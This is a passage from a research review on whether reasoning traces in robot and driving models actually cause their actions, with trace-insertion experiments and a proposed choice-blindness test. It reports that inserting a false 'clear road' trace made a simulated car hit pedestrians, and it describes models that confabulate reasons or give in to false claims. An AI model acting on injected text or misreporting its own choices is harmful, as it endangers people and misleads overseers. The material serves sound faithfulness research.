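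They then replaced ORION's text on an empty city street. One replacement came from ORION itself, at a moment when it was braking. Oddly, that text describes a clear road and recommends keeping the current speed. The table shows how far each replacement changed the distance that ORION planned to cover in three seconds, and its average speed when the replacement stayed in place throughout a drive:

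| Inserted text | Change in planned distance (m) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| ORION's own text | 0.00 | 6.45 |
| Text from a moment of braking | −0.43 | 5.43 |
| The same words, shuffled | −0.42 | 5.41 |
| "depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.82 | not reported |
| "depicts", 3 times in each answer | +0.23 | 8.18 |
| "depicts", 150 times in each answer | −3.72 | 3.53 |
| Pedestrian in the lane, stop | +0.19 | 8.17 |
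| Red light, stop | +0.22 | 8.18 |
| Clear road, accelerate | +0.17 | 6.35 |

Shuffling the words made almost no difference. Repeating "depicts", a word that appears in all of ORION's texts on this street, nearly doubled the effect of the coherent text. The texts that called for a stop made the car drive faster. At many steps, the generic description of the scene mattered more than the objects or the driving decision.

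These results show that ORION does not react to single meaningful words, since "pedestrian" and "red" pushed it in the wrong direction. The text does affect the trajectory, apparently through its length and some learned patterns in its wording, but its meaning does not. ORION's words and driving agree because both depend on the same images.

### Alpamayo brakes for a pedestrian in the text

For Alpamayo, Nguyen and colleagues wrote one-sentence traces in the model's own style. Two called for a stop, because of a pedestrian or a stationary car in the lane, and one called for acceleration because the road was clear. The roads were empty in every case. The table gives the average change in the distance that the model planned to cover in two seconds:

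| Inserted trace | Alpamayo 1.5, city street (m) | Alpamayo 1.5, suburb (m) | Alpamayo R1 (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate, clear road | +0.083 | +0.233 | +0.051 |
| Stop for the pedestrian | −0.346 | −0.334 | −0.043 |
| Stop for the car | −0.391 | −0.328 | −0.066 |

Unlike ORION's, these changes are all in the direction the text calls for. On the city street, Cohen's d, the average change divided by the standard deviation, was −0.98 for the pedestrian and −1.04 for the car. The standard deviation measures how much the change varies, and for the pedestrian, the average change of −0.346 metres implies a standard deviation of about 0.35 metres. If the changes followed a bell curve, a d of −1 would mean that the planned distance became shorter in about 84% of steps. Cohen's d measures how consistent the effect is, not how hard the car brakes.

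A shift of a third of a metre is small, but the car replans many times a second, so such shifts can add up. When the inserted trace stayed in place during a drive, the pedestrian text left the car 1.6 metres behind its normal position after two seconds and 14.9 metres behind after 5.9 seconds. With the car text it was 20.1 metres behind, about a third of the route. The acceleration text had no detectable effect on that drive. It had a large effect in the suburb, where Alpamayo 1.5 normally got stuck, writing about nonexistent speed bumps and animals. The car finished none of the four normal runs there, but finished every run with the acceleration text.

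Nguyen and colleagues describe R1's response as three to five times weaker than version 1.5's, but by their averages it was about eight times weaker for the pedestrian, six times for the car and 1.6 times for acceleration. R1's values of Cohen's d look as large as version 1.5's, but the two sets are not comparable because R1's come from the averages of whole runs, which vary less than single steps. Nguyen and colleagues credit reinforcement learning for version 1.5's stronger response, although the two versions also differ in other ways.

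The traces about the pedestrian and the car are identical except for the obstacle, and both begin with an instruction to stop, so Alpamayo 1.5 may have followed the stated manoeuvre without using the stated reason. A tester could separate the two by inserting only the reason ("there is a pedestrian in the lane") or only the command. Nguyen and colleagues did not run the scrambled-text control on Alpamayo either. The opposite effects of "stop" and "accelerate" make it unlikely that text length alone explains the results, but a policy that reacts to one or two keywords could still produce them.

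### When the obstacle is in plain view

Nguyen and colleagues also put obstacles on the simulated road and kept inserting a reasoning trace that described the road as clear and called for acceleration. Alpamayo 1.5 always stopped without the inserted trace, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. When a stopped car filled the lane, the inserted trace had no effect.

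Nguyen and colleagues conclude that text can override the images only when the obstacle is not too visible. The contrast between the pedestrians and the car supports this, though four runs each are too few to interpret the difference between the two pedestrian positions. The conclusion also fits the finding in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* that text matters less once a model strongly prefers an action. Testing only on empty roads will therefore overstate the text's influence in traffic.

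The simulator may exaggerate the influence too. Alpamayo learned from real camera images, but licensing restrictions kept Nguyen and colleagues from testing it on such data. They suspect that CARLA's artificial images weaken its vision and make it rely more on the text, so they treat the effect sizes as upper limits. This caveat does not apply to ORION, which was trained on images from CARLA. Nguyen and colleagues expect Alpamayo to respond in the same direction on real images because its action expert reads the trace directly. That argument is not very strong, because R1 has the same architecture and barely responded.

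Karnik and colleagues used 888 clips of recorded driving in a different simulator, with scenes that are probably closer to Alpamayo's training data. They steered the trace as the policy wrote it instead of inserting a finished one. They trained a separate model to predict from the images and the partial trace whether the finished trace would be correct, and to change the odds of the next word when a mistake looked likely. The share of traces that a judge model rated correct rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. They did not change the policy itself, so any consistent improvement in driving came through the text.

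The driving improved, mostly where it had been bad. On the 300 clips where the unaided policy strayed furthest from the recorded route, collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7%, and the average maximum distance from the route fell from 67 to 60 metres. Across all 888 clips, the fall in collisions was not statistically significant. Karnik and colleagues also report that the number of statements about braking rose from 2,701 to 6,066 on the difficult clips, and that the total change in speed after them went from −8.4 to −24.0 metres per second. If those totals are sums over all the statements, the average slowdown per statement was only 0.003 to 0.004 metres per second. The collision and route results are much better evidence that the text influenced the driving.

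### A correct trace against a wrong instruction

The results for DeepThinkVLA are harder to reconcile. Trinh and colleagues asked whether an attacker could sabotage a robot by altering its trace, but their experiment also measures how much the trace influences the action. They used LIBERO's ten Goal tasks, where only language determines what to do. They replaced every object name in a trace with another from a list of 29, using the same replacement each time a name appeared. In one episode, the task was to turn on the stove, and the edited trace ended "Turn the knob on the cream cheese."

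They applied the same edit to instructions. With a wrong instruction, the policy either wrote its own trace, which was then usually wrong as well, or received a correct one:

| Instruction | Reasoning trace | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written by the policy | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names replaced | 76.5% |
| Object names replaced | Written by the policy from that instruction | 11.5% |
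| Object names replaced | Correct trace inserted | 59.3% |

The rise from 11.5% to 59.3% is the most convincing result. Almost any disturbance can make a robot fail, so the drop from 97.3% to 76.5% could be due to the disturbance alone. But a disturbance is unlikely to make the robot do the right task when its instruction names the wrong objects, so the correct trace must have supplied information that the policy used.

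Each percentage comes from 600 episodes, but Trinh and colleagues treated the ten tasks, not the episodes, as the unit of analysis. Episodes of the same task differ only in their starting positions, whereas the effect of the trace varies greatly from task to task. The correct trace added 87 percentage points for turning on the stove and only 10 for putting the wine bottle on the rack. More stove episodes would make the stove figure more precise but wouldn't show how the trace affects other tasks. The researchers therefore averaged the episodes of each task and compared ten pairs of averages. Success rose in all ten, which would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening if rises and falls were equally likely.

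Before inserting correct traces, Trinh and colleagues registered the hypothesis that the trace, rather than the instruction, determines which object the policy acts on. They predicted that success with a correct trace and a wrong instruction would be 5 to 15 points below normal. It was 38.0 points below, a result they had agreed in advance would count against the hypothesis. The instruction evidently has a strong influence that does not pass through the trace, though some of the drop may come from the difficulty of handling two conflicting texts at once. They suggest rewording the instruction with synonyms to measure how much rewording alone lowers success when the texts don't conflict.

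The insertion procedure was also flawed because it put the markers around each inserted trace twice. Trinh and colleagues checked self-replacement at only one state, where it changed the numbers in the first action by up to 0.024, compared with 0.126 for an edit to the object names. They ran no complete episodes with self-replacement, so part of the 20.8-point loss from a wrong trace could come from the insertion. But the correct traces helped despite going through the same procedure, so the flaw cannot explain the rise to 59.3%. In an earlier round of tests, inserting traces with their sentences in random order changed average success by no more than about a point, which suggests that the insertion alone does little damage.

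Success rates also do not show what the arm did when it failed. To see this, Trinh and colleagues rendered five of the stove episodes in which the trace was wrong. The arm succeeded in the three where the trace named something absent from the scene (a basket, a moka pot and milk). In the other two, the trace named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the arm reached for it. Five episodes of one task are very few, but they suggest that DeepThinkVLA follows a wrong name when the named object is present and otherwise relies on the instruction and the image. If so, the 20.8-point loss understates the influence of the trace, because most of the 29 names on the list were of objects not in the scene.

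### The same policy with reversed claims

Karnik and colleagues tested DeepThinkVLA by reversing one type of claim at a time, for example from "is now holding" to "is now not holding". They ran the same 100 episodes with each kind of trace:

| Reasoning trace | Success | Change in points (95% interval) | Gripper commands that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the policy | 86% | | |
| Corrected | 89% | +3 (−2 to 8) | 19.1% |
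| Grasp state reversed | 87% | +1 (−4 to 6) | 26.7% |
| Object identity changed | 87% | +1 (−5 to 7) | 25.8% |
| Spatial claims reversed | 88% | +2 (−3 to 8) | 24.2% |
| Action reversed | 91% | +5 (0 to 10) | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | +4 (−1 to 9) | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | +5 (0 to 10) | 18.6% |

No edit reduced success, and the policy did at least as well with gibberish as with a corrected trace. The edits changed the gripper commands, but none detectably changed how close the gripper came to the target object. The largest average change in that distance was 1.3 millimetres.

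The gripper figures need some caution, because Karnik and colleagues report no self-replacement control. They also compared complete runs in closed loop. If an edit slightly changes the arm's path, the arm may grasp the same object a moment later, and the comparison would count that as a different command. Restoring the same state before every edit, as in the cup test, avoids this problem.

In a larger set of 1,509 episodes, about 81% of the policy's own traces stated an intention to grasp or release something. The gripper moved in the stated direction by more than 2 millimetres in only 9.0% of these cases. It moved that far in the opposite direction in 14.9% and stayed within 2 millimetres in the other 76.1%. The match was worst for intentions to release, where the gripper closed in 23.7% of cases and opened in 8.7%.

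The 76.1% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. An action chunk contains only ten short movements, so an arm that is still approaching a bowl may have no reason to close its gripper yet, and a gripper that already holds the bowl cannot close much further. Karnik and colleagues identified intentions by keyword search, which could also pick up a plan to release the object later. The movements in the wrong direction are harder to explain away.

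Karnik and colleagues also steered the text towards correct claims. With the method that improved Alpamayo's driving, correct claims about whether DeepThinkVLA was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and correct choices of action rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. The success rate barely changed, from 78.9% to 78.3%. The steering turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures, so the text affected the arm but didn't reliably improve its performance. The gripper moved as stated in 14.0% of cases, up from 9.0%. It may have followed the text more often, or the more accurate text may just have better described what the gripper was about to do anyway.

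### Why the two studies disagree about DeepThinkVLA

Trinh and colleagues found that the trace strongly influences DeepThinkVLA, while Karnik and colleagues found hardly any useful influence. The two studies disagree about the effects of object names and random text, but they agree that spatial claims in the trace have little effect on the model. In their earlier tests on 40 LIBERO tasks, Trinh and colleagues also reversed all the directions in the trace, such as left and right, and had another language model write plausible but wrong traces. Neither edit noticeably changed average success.

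Sampling error alone is a poor explanation for the gap between the two results, although Karnik and colleagues ran only 100 episodes per condition and Trinh and colleagues ran 2,400. In Trinh and colleagues' earlier tests, replacing object names lowered performance by 19.3 points on the Goal tasks, 6.2 on the tasks with two identical bowls, 4.7 on the long tasks and 3.2 on the tasks with a basket. The average loss was 8.35 points, with an interval of about 5 to 12. Karnik and colleagues' interval for changes to object identity runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 7, so it excludes that average. Allowing for the uncertainty in both results, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in a hundred times.

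That calculation assumes that Karnik and colleagues drew their episodes evenly from the four groups, but they do not say which groups they used. The mix matters a lot, because the policy needs language to know the goal in the Goal tasks but rarely in the long ones. Without the Goal tasks, the average loss in Trinh and colleagues' tests would be 4.7 points, just inside Karnik and colleagues' interval.

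The two studies also edited the traces differently. Trinh and colleagues replaced every object name. Karnik and colleagues changed one type of claim and left traces without such a claim unchanged, so the policy may have received many unedited traces. This could explain why the results for object names differed, but not the results for random text, because both studies replaced the whole trace in that test. Random text lowered performance by 5.3 points on average in Trinh and colleagues' tests, while Karnik and colleagues' interval for gibberish includes losses of at most 1 point. Here too, most of the difference comes from the Goal tasks, where performance fell by 16.5 points, compared with an average of about 1.6 in the other three groups.

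The scenes are a less likely cause of the difference between the studies. Karnik and colleagues did their main robot-arm evaluation on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the lighting and textures and adds distracting objects. If their 100 episodes came from it too, the images were harder to interpret than in Trinh and colleagues' tests. If Nguyen and colleagues are right about Alpamayo in CARLA, harder images should have made the policy rely more on the text. Reinforcement learning doesn't explain the difference either, since both studies used a version of the policy trained with it.

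The best available explanation is therefore that few of the tasks came from the Goal group, and perhaps also that the edits to object names were weaker. This remains a guess until someone runs both sets of edits on the same tasks.

A policy can also do without its trace and still be misled by a wrong one. In *DeepThinkVLA*, the paper that introduced the policy, Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that meaningless placeholders worked about as well as the full trace, while random text did much worse. They suggest that the policy falls back on its images when it has no usable trace. This would explain why Karnik and colleagues saw no harm from removing the trace, but not why gibberish was harmless too. Trinh and colleagues also tested filler and found almost no effect, but their two accounts of the test differ. The filler replaced the trace in the earlier account but was added to it in the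 later one, which would leave the original object names in place.

### Which part of the action the words affect

The influence of a trace also depends on which part of the action the tester measures. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained one kind of driving model at the carmaker Li Auto for two tasks, choosing a direction such as left or right and planning a path to a target. Inserting a fixed, unrelated trace cut the F1 score for directions from 72.1% to 11.8%, but the average error of the planned path rose only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. Reversing only the direction words in the model's own trace similarly gave an F1 score of 16.8% and a path error of 1.88 metres.

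To measure this dependence, they compared the probability of the correct output with the real trace and with padding of the same length:

$$c_r = \log p(d \mid v, p, r) - \log p(d \mid v, p, \tilde{r})$$

Here $d$ is the correct output, $v$ the images, $p$ the prompt, $r$ the trace and $\tilde{r}$ the padding. The average was 1.81 for directions, so the real trace made the correct direction about six times as probable ($e^{1.81} \approx 6.1$). For paths it was 0.09, an increase of about 9%. The trace strongly influenced the choice of direction but did not improve it, since the model chose directions slightly better, with an F1 score of 73.5%, when its developers trained it without traces.

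The model can take a direction from its trace because a direction is a single word, but a path has many details that only the images contain. Similarly, in DeepThinkVLA, the trace may determine which object the arm goes for, while the exact moment to close the gripper may depend on the camera images. If so, measuring only the gripper will miss much of the trace's influence, and measuring only the choice of object will overestimate how much of the movement the trace explains.

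## Replacing the action and asking for the reason

A choice blindness experiment is the reverse of rewriting a trace, because the tester replaces the action and examines the words that follow. For example, after the arm takes the red cup, the tester shows the policy a recording in which it takes the blue cup, then asks why it took the blue cup.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment on a VLA, but researchers have run closely related experiments on language models and on people who rate AI answers.

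In the nearest work on a robot policy, *Says Left, Reaches Right*, Palnitkar and Kurdydyk (2026) studied G0.5, a VLA that outputs its plan and its movements as a single stream of tokens. When they edited the internal states that predict the next words, the named hand changed in 88% of the plans that named one, but the arm switched in none of 35 reaches. When they forced the plan and the token that selects an arm to the other side, the other arm reached in 9% of cases. This rose to 60% when they also replaced the memory in the network's recurrent layers with memory from an instruction naming the other hand. They read these movements from predicted action chunks, without running a robot, and did not ask G0.5 to explain anything. But if its answers to questions depend on the same states as its plans, its explanations of what moved its arm would be unreliable.

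### People and models told they chose the other answer

Companies that train chatbots pay people to compare pairs of AI answers. Wu (2026) used this task for a choice blindness experiment in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs. For four of those pairs, Wu showed them the rejected answer on the next page, labeled as their selection, and asked for a reason. Workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 workers objected to none.

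Wu then had language models trace each reason to one of the two answers, without telling them which swaps participants had detected:

| What the participant wrote | Swap trials |
|---|---|
| That the answer shown was not the one selected | 18 (9%) |
| A reason that fits the answer shown | 42 (21%) |
| A reason that fits the answer originally selected | 69 (34.5%) |
| A reason too general to trace | 71 (35.5%) |

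Participants clearly gave a reason for the answer they had rejected in only 42 of the 182 missed swaps. One participant praised such an answer as specific and accurate, although it claimed that Lucifer "is a planet". In the 69 cases where the reason fit the original choice, participants might have remembered that choice, or they might have already decided what to write and barely read the new page. Wu reports how raters matched reasons to answers only for swap trials, so it is unclear how often they matched a reason to the wrong answer. The choices were also hard. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, and people miss more swaps when they have no strong preference.

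Wu also tested fifteen language models. Each chose an answer and gave its reasons, then received a calm message saying it had preferred the other answer and asking it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the claim in at most 1.5% of 200 trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

The low rates are less impressive because the model could catch the error by rereading its first answer, which was still in its context. Wu therefore ran the test again with the first answer cut to a bare label, such as "B". DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although the label still contradicted the message. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models and fell in one, while six caught nearly every error whether or not their original reasons were in the context.

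In a third condition, Wu correctly told the models which answer they had chosen but said the other was much better and urged them to reconsider. The median acceptance rate was 91.4% across the thirteen models that received the intended wording. This rate measures how easily a model gives in, not whether it fails to notice a swap, but it shows how much a hint of disapproval in the tester's question could distort the result.

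### Words inserted into a model's output

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude models to read a sentence and say which word came to mind. Lindsey filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that or it was an accident. The models usually said it was an accident.

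Lindsey then added an internal state to match the inserted word. To find the state for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's internal activity when it was asked to talk about bread and subtracted its average activity when it was asked to talk about other words. Claude Opus 4.1 more often said it had meant the word when Lindsey added this state while it processed the sentence, before it reached the inserted word. It also made up an explanation of why "bread" had come to mind.

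The timing and content of the planted state both mattered. Planting a state for an unrelated word had less effect, and planting the right state only after the inserted word did not produce a similar effect. The model's verdict therefore depended partly on its state before the word appeared, and rereading the conversation could not explain that dependence. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable. In a related test, Opus 4.1 noticed and named a planted concept only about 20% of the time.

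In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) studied how a model might make this comparison. When they told Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, it had largely settled on a food before writing its first word. They made its answer start with "Haggis is" and asked whether someone else had supplied the beginning. Across five topics of this kind, the model gave a probability of 56% to 99% that someone had. They then replaced the cached keys and values for the question with those from a question about haggis. The probability fell below 1% for four topics and to 16% for the fifth.

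The reverse exchange led the model to disown answers it had written freely, on all eight topics tested. It worked even after the model had finished its answer, so the model seems to compare its intention with its words only when someone asks. A tester with access to a VLA's cache could run the same test with the cups by inserting cached states from a policy told to take the blue cup.

A model can also react to a replaced answer without mentioning the replacement. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found questions on which models had stable preferences, such as whether they prefer indie or blockbuster games, and inserted text arguing for the opposite choice. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never denied writing its own text. But it returned to its usual preference without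 identifying the insertion in 28% of trials where a complete false answer had been inserted earlier in the conversation. In another test, models almost never mentioned a replaced answer when the tester only told them to continue.

### Setting up the swap with two cups

The policy has to be able to answer questions about what an arm did. *Vlaser* (2025) describes a VLA that takes such questions. In one example, it sees two frames and has to say whether the arm lifted a cup, poured all the nuts into it, poured some of them, or did nothing. With a policy that passes, the tester can proceed as follows:

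1. Save the starting state of the table and run the policy from it with different random seeds until it has successfully taken each cup several times.
2. Choose one run as the original, for example one in which the arm took the red cup. Store its images, joint positions, trace, actions and cache.
3. Render two recordings from the same camera, one of the original run and one of a run in which the arm took the blue cup.
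4. On an unswapped trial, give the policy the recording of the original run as a record of what it did. On a swap trial, give it the other recording, with joint positions to match.
5. Ask "Why did you take this cup?" without naming a colour or commenting on the choice.
6. After the answer, ask whether the recording shows what the policy did. Then return the arm to the start and let it choose again.

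The red cup should be the original choice in half the trials and the blue cup in the other half. Otherwise a preference for explaining one colour could look like an effect of the swap.

Taking the swapped action from another run of the same policy ensures that both actions are ones the policy really produces in that scene. An animator or a different robot program might move the arm in a way this policy never does, and the policy could then reject the action for its style of movement without having any information about its own choice. But because only chance separates the two actions, it is harder to interpret the policy's acceptance of the swapped one.

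Robot policies are easier to test repeatedly than people, who become suspicious of later trials once they catch a swap. A tester can restore the policy to its saved state before each trial, so earlier trials don't affect later ones. The tester can also use the same original choice in both a swapped and an unswapped trial.

### What the policy keeps from its choice

A person who picks a face can remember it, but a policy may have no record of its choice, depending on what information it retains from when it made the choice.

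Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, demonstrates the problem in two language models that were told to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same internal state, but the models' later answers were spread across the ten options, so they had not yet made a particular choice when they replied. When Shkolnikov let a model pick an option at random and put that option into the conversation, the model kept that option in about 99% of cases.

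The same reasoning applies to the cups. Suppose the policy receives only the starting image, the instruction and a recording of the blue cup. Its input is then identical whether it had originally taken the red cup or the blue one, so it could not detect a swap even in principle. The tester needs to compare versions of the test that leave different things in place:

| What remains from the original choice | How the policy could detect the swap |
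|---|---|
| The trace, as text | By reading it |
| The cached states for the original action, but no trace | By using an internal record of the choice |
| Neither | It could not, except by guessing from the scene |

If the trace says "take the red cup", a policy that objects to a recording of the blue cup may only be comparing two pieces of its input. Wu's models were in the same situation when their first answers were in view. Removing the trace but keeping the cached action is closest to the human experiment. The tester also has to remove the trace's cache entries and any later entries that could carry information from it, or the policy could still use that information. Recomputing the action's entries without the trace would work, since the action tokens still show which cup was taken.

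Not every policy allows this middle version. In Alpamayo, the action expert sends nothing back to the language model, so the model receives the original trajectory only through later images and the record of motion. For such a policy, removing the trace and replacing the motion record leaves the model with no information about the original choice. The acceptance rate in that condition is a floor for comparison with the version that keeps the trace.

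### Diverting the arm partway

Asking the policy a question signals that the tester expects an explanation. The tester can avoid this by replacing the action while the task is still running. For example, after the policy starts towards the red cup, the tester replaces the next few action chunks with ones that lead to the blue cup, then returns control and reads the next trace. This method also works for policies that write traces but cannot answer questions.

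In its next trace, the policy might state that the arm is off course and has to go back to the red cup, which would count as detection. It might instead give a reason for taking the blue cup. But a policy that receives only the current image has no record that it had planned to take the red cup. Continuing to the nearby blue cup is a sensible new plan for such a policy, and it can truthfully give that cup's position as the reason.

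The test therefore needs a policy that carries its earlier words forward, such as the one Lu and colleagues built, which keeps a written list of subtasks. If the list contains "reach for the red cup" and the arm is diverted to the blue one, the tester can see whether the next entries record the change, justify it, or continue as if the arm had reached the red cup. The first entry after the diversion may be misleading, because this policy writes each entry while the arm is moving and might have started that one before the arm changed direction.

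An entry might also omit the diversion because the policy perceived it poorly or not at all. *HumanCLAW* (2026) tested nine vision-language models that controlled a simulated human body and concluded that none of them perceived its own body. In one run, the model's arm knocked over a chair in plain view, and the model never registered the contact. Those models received images and text but no joint positions, so a VLA with joint sensors might do better. The tester can check by pushing the arm aside on its way to the red cup. If the trace doesn't mention the push either, its failure to mention the blue cup is weak evidence of anything like choice blindness.

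Interrupting the policy can also change its next trace, whatever the arm does. To control for this, the tester takes over in the same way but sends the policy's own next actions, so the arm continues to the red cup.

### Sorting the answers

Wu's four categories carry over to robots, but only if the scene makes the reasons easy to tell apart. Suppose the red cup is closer to the gripper and the blue cup has its handle turned towards it. The arm took the red cup, and the recording shows it taking the blue one. The policy's answers might then look like this:

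| Category | Invented answer on this swap trial |
|---|---|
| Detection | "I took the red cup, not this one." |
| Reason that fits the swapped act | "Its handle was facing the gripper." |
| Reason that fits the original act | "It was the closer cup." |
| Generic reason | "You asked me to pick up a cup." |

The policy accepts the swap in the last three categories, since it doesn't object in any of them. As with the swapped faces, a reason is clearly confabulated only if it fits the swapped action and not the original. In Wu's experiment on people, the acceptance rate was 91% and the rate of clear confabulation was 21%, so a tester who reports only the acceptance rate will greatly overstate how much the policy made up.

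An answer such as "it was closer" is false of the cup in the recording. It could come from a record of the original choice, but it could also be the policy's stock answer about any cup. Unswapped trials in which the policy took the blue cup help distinguish the two. If it says "it was closer" just as often in those trials, the answer carries no information about the original act.

Raters should see the scene, both actions and the answer, but not which action was the original. They should also sort the unswapped trials, because policies can give wrong accounts even when the action hasn't been swapped. *Honest Lying* (2026) examined agents that wrote reflections after failing simulated household tasks. In the 16 environments where the agents had become stuck, none of 121 reflections mentioned the correct target object. In one of these environments, the task was to put a cool mug in a coffee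 machine, and all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

Behaviour needs a separate score from the verbal explanation. If a policy gives a reason for choosing the blue cup but returns to the red one whenever the tester lets it choose again, some trace of its original choice may have survived the swap. A strong general preference for the red cup would produce the same behaviour, but the tester can check for that preference in the original runs.

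When people do not report a swap, their pupils still widen, and a tester with access to the output probabilities can look for a similar signal. G. and Lindsey found that language models were more uncertain about their next word when continuing text they had not written. This signal did not depend on the mechanism behind the models' explicit verdicts, so it could appear even when a model did not report detecting anything. It grew with model size and was essentially absent at about two billion parameters. G0.5 is built on a model that small, so a lack of extra uncertainty would be little evidence that it had missed the swap.

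### Comparing the policy with an observer

Suppose a tester runs 200 unswapped and 200 swapped trials, with the trace removed and the cached action kept. A second model answers the same questions about the same recordings. All the numbers here are invented:

| | True acts accepted | Swapped acts accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 190 of 200 (95%) | 150 of 200 (75%) | 20 points |
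| Observer | 188 of 200 (94%) | 148 of 200 (74%) | 20 points |

The policy accepted 75% of the swapped actions, with a 95% interval of 68.6% to 80.5%. It accepted them less often than its true actions, so it appears to have remembered some of its choices.

The observer makes this interpretation doubtful. It had no access to the policy's internal states, yet it separated true acts from swapped ones equally well. It could have done so from the scene. If the policy usually takes the closer cup, for instance, a recording of the farther cup is more likely to be a swap, and anyone who sees the table can work that out. Privileged access means having information about one's own states that an outside observer lacks. A simple measure of it is the policy's difference minus the observer's:

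$$G = (a_{\text{true}} - a_{\text{swap}})_{\text{policy}} - (a_{\text{true}} - a_{\text{swap}})_{\text{observer}}$$

Here $a$ is an acceptance rate, and $G = 0.20 - 0.20 = 0$. This result gives no evidence of privileged access, but 200 trials of each kind are too few to rule it out. If the errors are independent, the margin on $G$ is about 10 points either way. If the observer had accepted 180 of the swapped acts instead of 148, the difference between its acceptance rates would have been 4 points, and $G$ would have been 16 points with a margin of about 9. That would be evidence of privileged access.

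Even then, the observer might just be worse at understanding the recordings. Research on language models shows that the choice of observer matters a great deal. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, measured which of two sentences each of 21 models assigned a higher probability, then asked the models which sentence was better English. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a close relative's probabilities. They found no such advantage, since models that resembled each other, such as two trained from different random starting points, predicted each other about as well as themselves.

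This makes some of the more favourable evidence hard to interpret. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of itself help predict its behaviour better than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. But the other models came from different families, so their explanations could have helped less because those models were less similar to the one being explained. An earlier experiment by Binder and colleagues, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on the same examples. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) made a similar comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

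A correct self-report can also come from evidence that anyone could use. One language model correctly reported its sampling temperature after writing a sentence, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports that another model could infer the temperature from the text just as accurately.

Knowledge of its general habits could also help a robot policy recognise many swaps without any record of what it did on that occasion. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses models that learned to make choices using random weights and could then report those weights, although they could not see their own choices. Training may simply have stored a fact about their preferences. A robot policy could similarly have learned that it tends to take the closer cup.

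The best observer is therefore a fresh copy of the same policy, which has the same abilities and tendencies. It receives the same images and text but not the cached states from the original choice. If the policy keeps nothing beyond images and text, the two have identical inputs, and $G$ can differ from zero only by chance. The tester can add a different model as a second observer to find out how much an unrelated model can infer.

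Telling the policy to ignore its memory is no substitute for a fresh copy. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two language models decisions such as whether to approve a loan. They asked each model what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race and gender, and compared this with its answer when that information was missing. Asking this more than doubled the average gap between the model's answer and the one it gave without the information, from 1.34 to 5.46 on a log-odds scale for Qwen2.5-7B and from 3.85 to 9.24 for GPT-4.1.

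### Questions and recordings that spoil the test

The question "Why did you take this cup?" presupposes that the policy took it. The human experiments also presupposed the swapped choice, because otherwise there would be no swap to accept. The tester can measure how much the wording affects the answers by asking some copies of the policy to "describe what happened and why" instead. Wang and colleagues found that detection varied greatly with the question. Under the most helpful wording and conditions they measured, Opus 4.5 identified 95% of the passages inserted into its reasoning. Warning models in advance that someone might alter their words also raised detection, but it caused more false alarms. The tester should therefore wait until the end to ask directly whether the recording is genuine.

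The recording itself can influence the answer. In a pilot for *EgoGapBench* (2026), vision-language models had to choose the camera wearer's action from five options. When the fifth option was an action from an unrelated video, GPT-4o and a Gemini model chose it about 10% of the time. When it was something another person was doing in the scene, they chose it 35.0% and 51.6% of the time, respectively. A policy might likewise accept the blue cup because it tends to treat whatever action it sees as its own.

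To test whether calling an action the policy's own affects its explanation, the tester can show the same recording and say that another robot took the cup. If the policy gives the same reasons, the label made no difference. Such labels do affect at least some language models. Kumaran and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, found that a model favoured an answer it had given earlier, but that this bias largely disappeared when they attributed the answer to another model. The word "I" in the policy's explanation is not enough to show such an effect, because a model can write about itself without recognising itself. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026) found that vision-language agents often wrote coherently about themselves without having identified their own bodies in a mirror.

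Small differences between the recordings can reveal the swap. When Wang and colleagues tested whether models recognised their own work on software tasks, their program had inserted hidden formatting tags into some of GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a clue, and removing them substantially changed the results. For the cups, the tester should render true and swapped recordings with the same program, length and compression. Both runs also need to succeed, because some of the models in that study were more likely to claim successful work as their own. A policy might therefore deny that a recording is its own just because the arm dropped the cup.

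A policy with little training in answering questions may agree with everything. The tester can check this by including a recording that the policy should always reject, such as one in which the arm knocks both cups off the table. If the policy explains that too, its acceptance of the blue cup is uninformative. The policy also needs a trial in which the tester knows the reason for its choice. Shkolnikov's models could repeat a reason for their choice when it was in their context beforehand. For the arm, a comparable instruction is "take the cup next to the sponge". If the policy takes that cup but cannot mention the sponge when asked why, it is unable to answer the question, and its answers on swap trials don't show whether it confabulates.

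## Adding a hidden cause and checking whether the explanation names it

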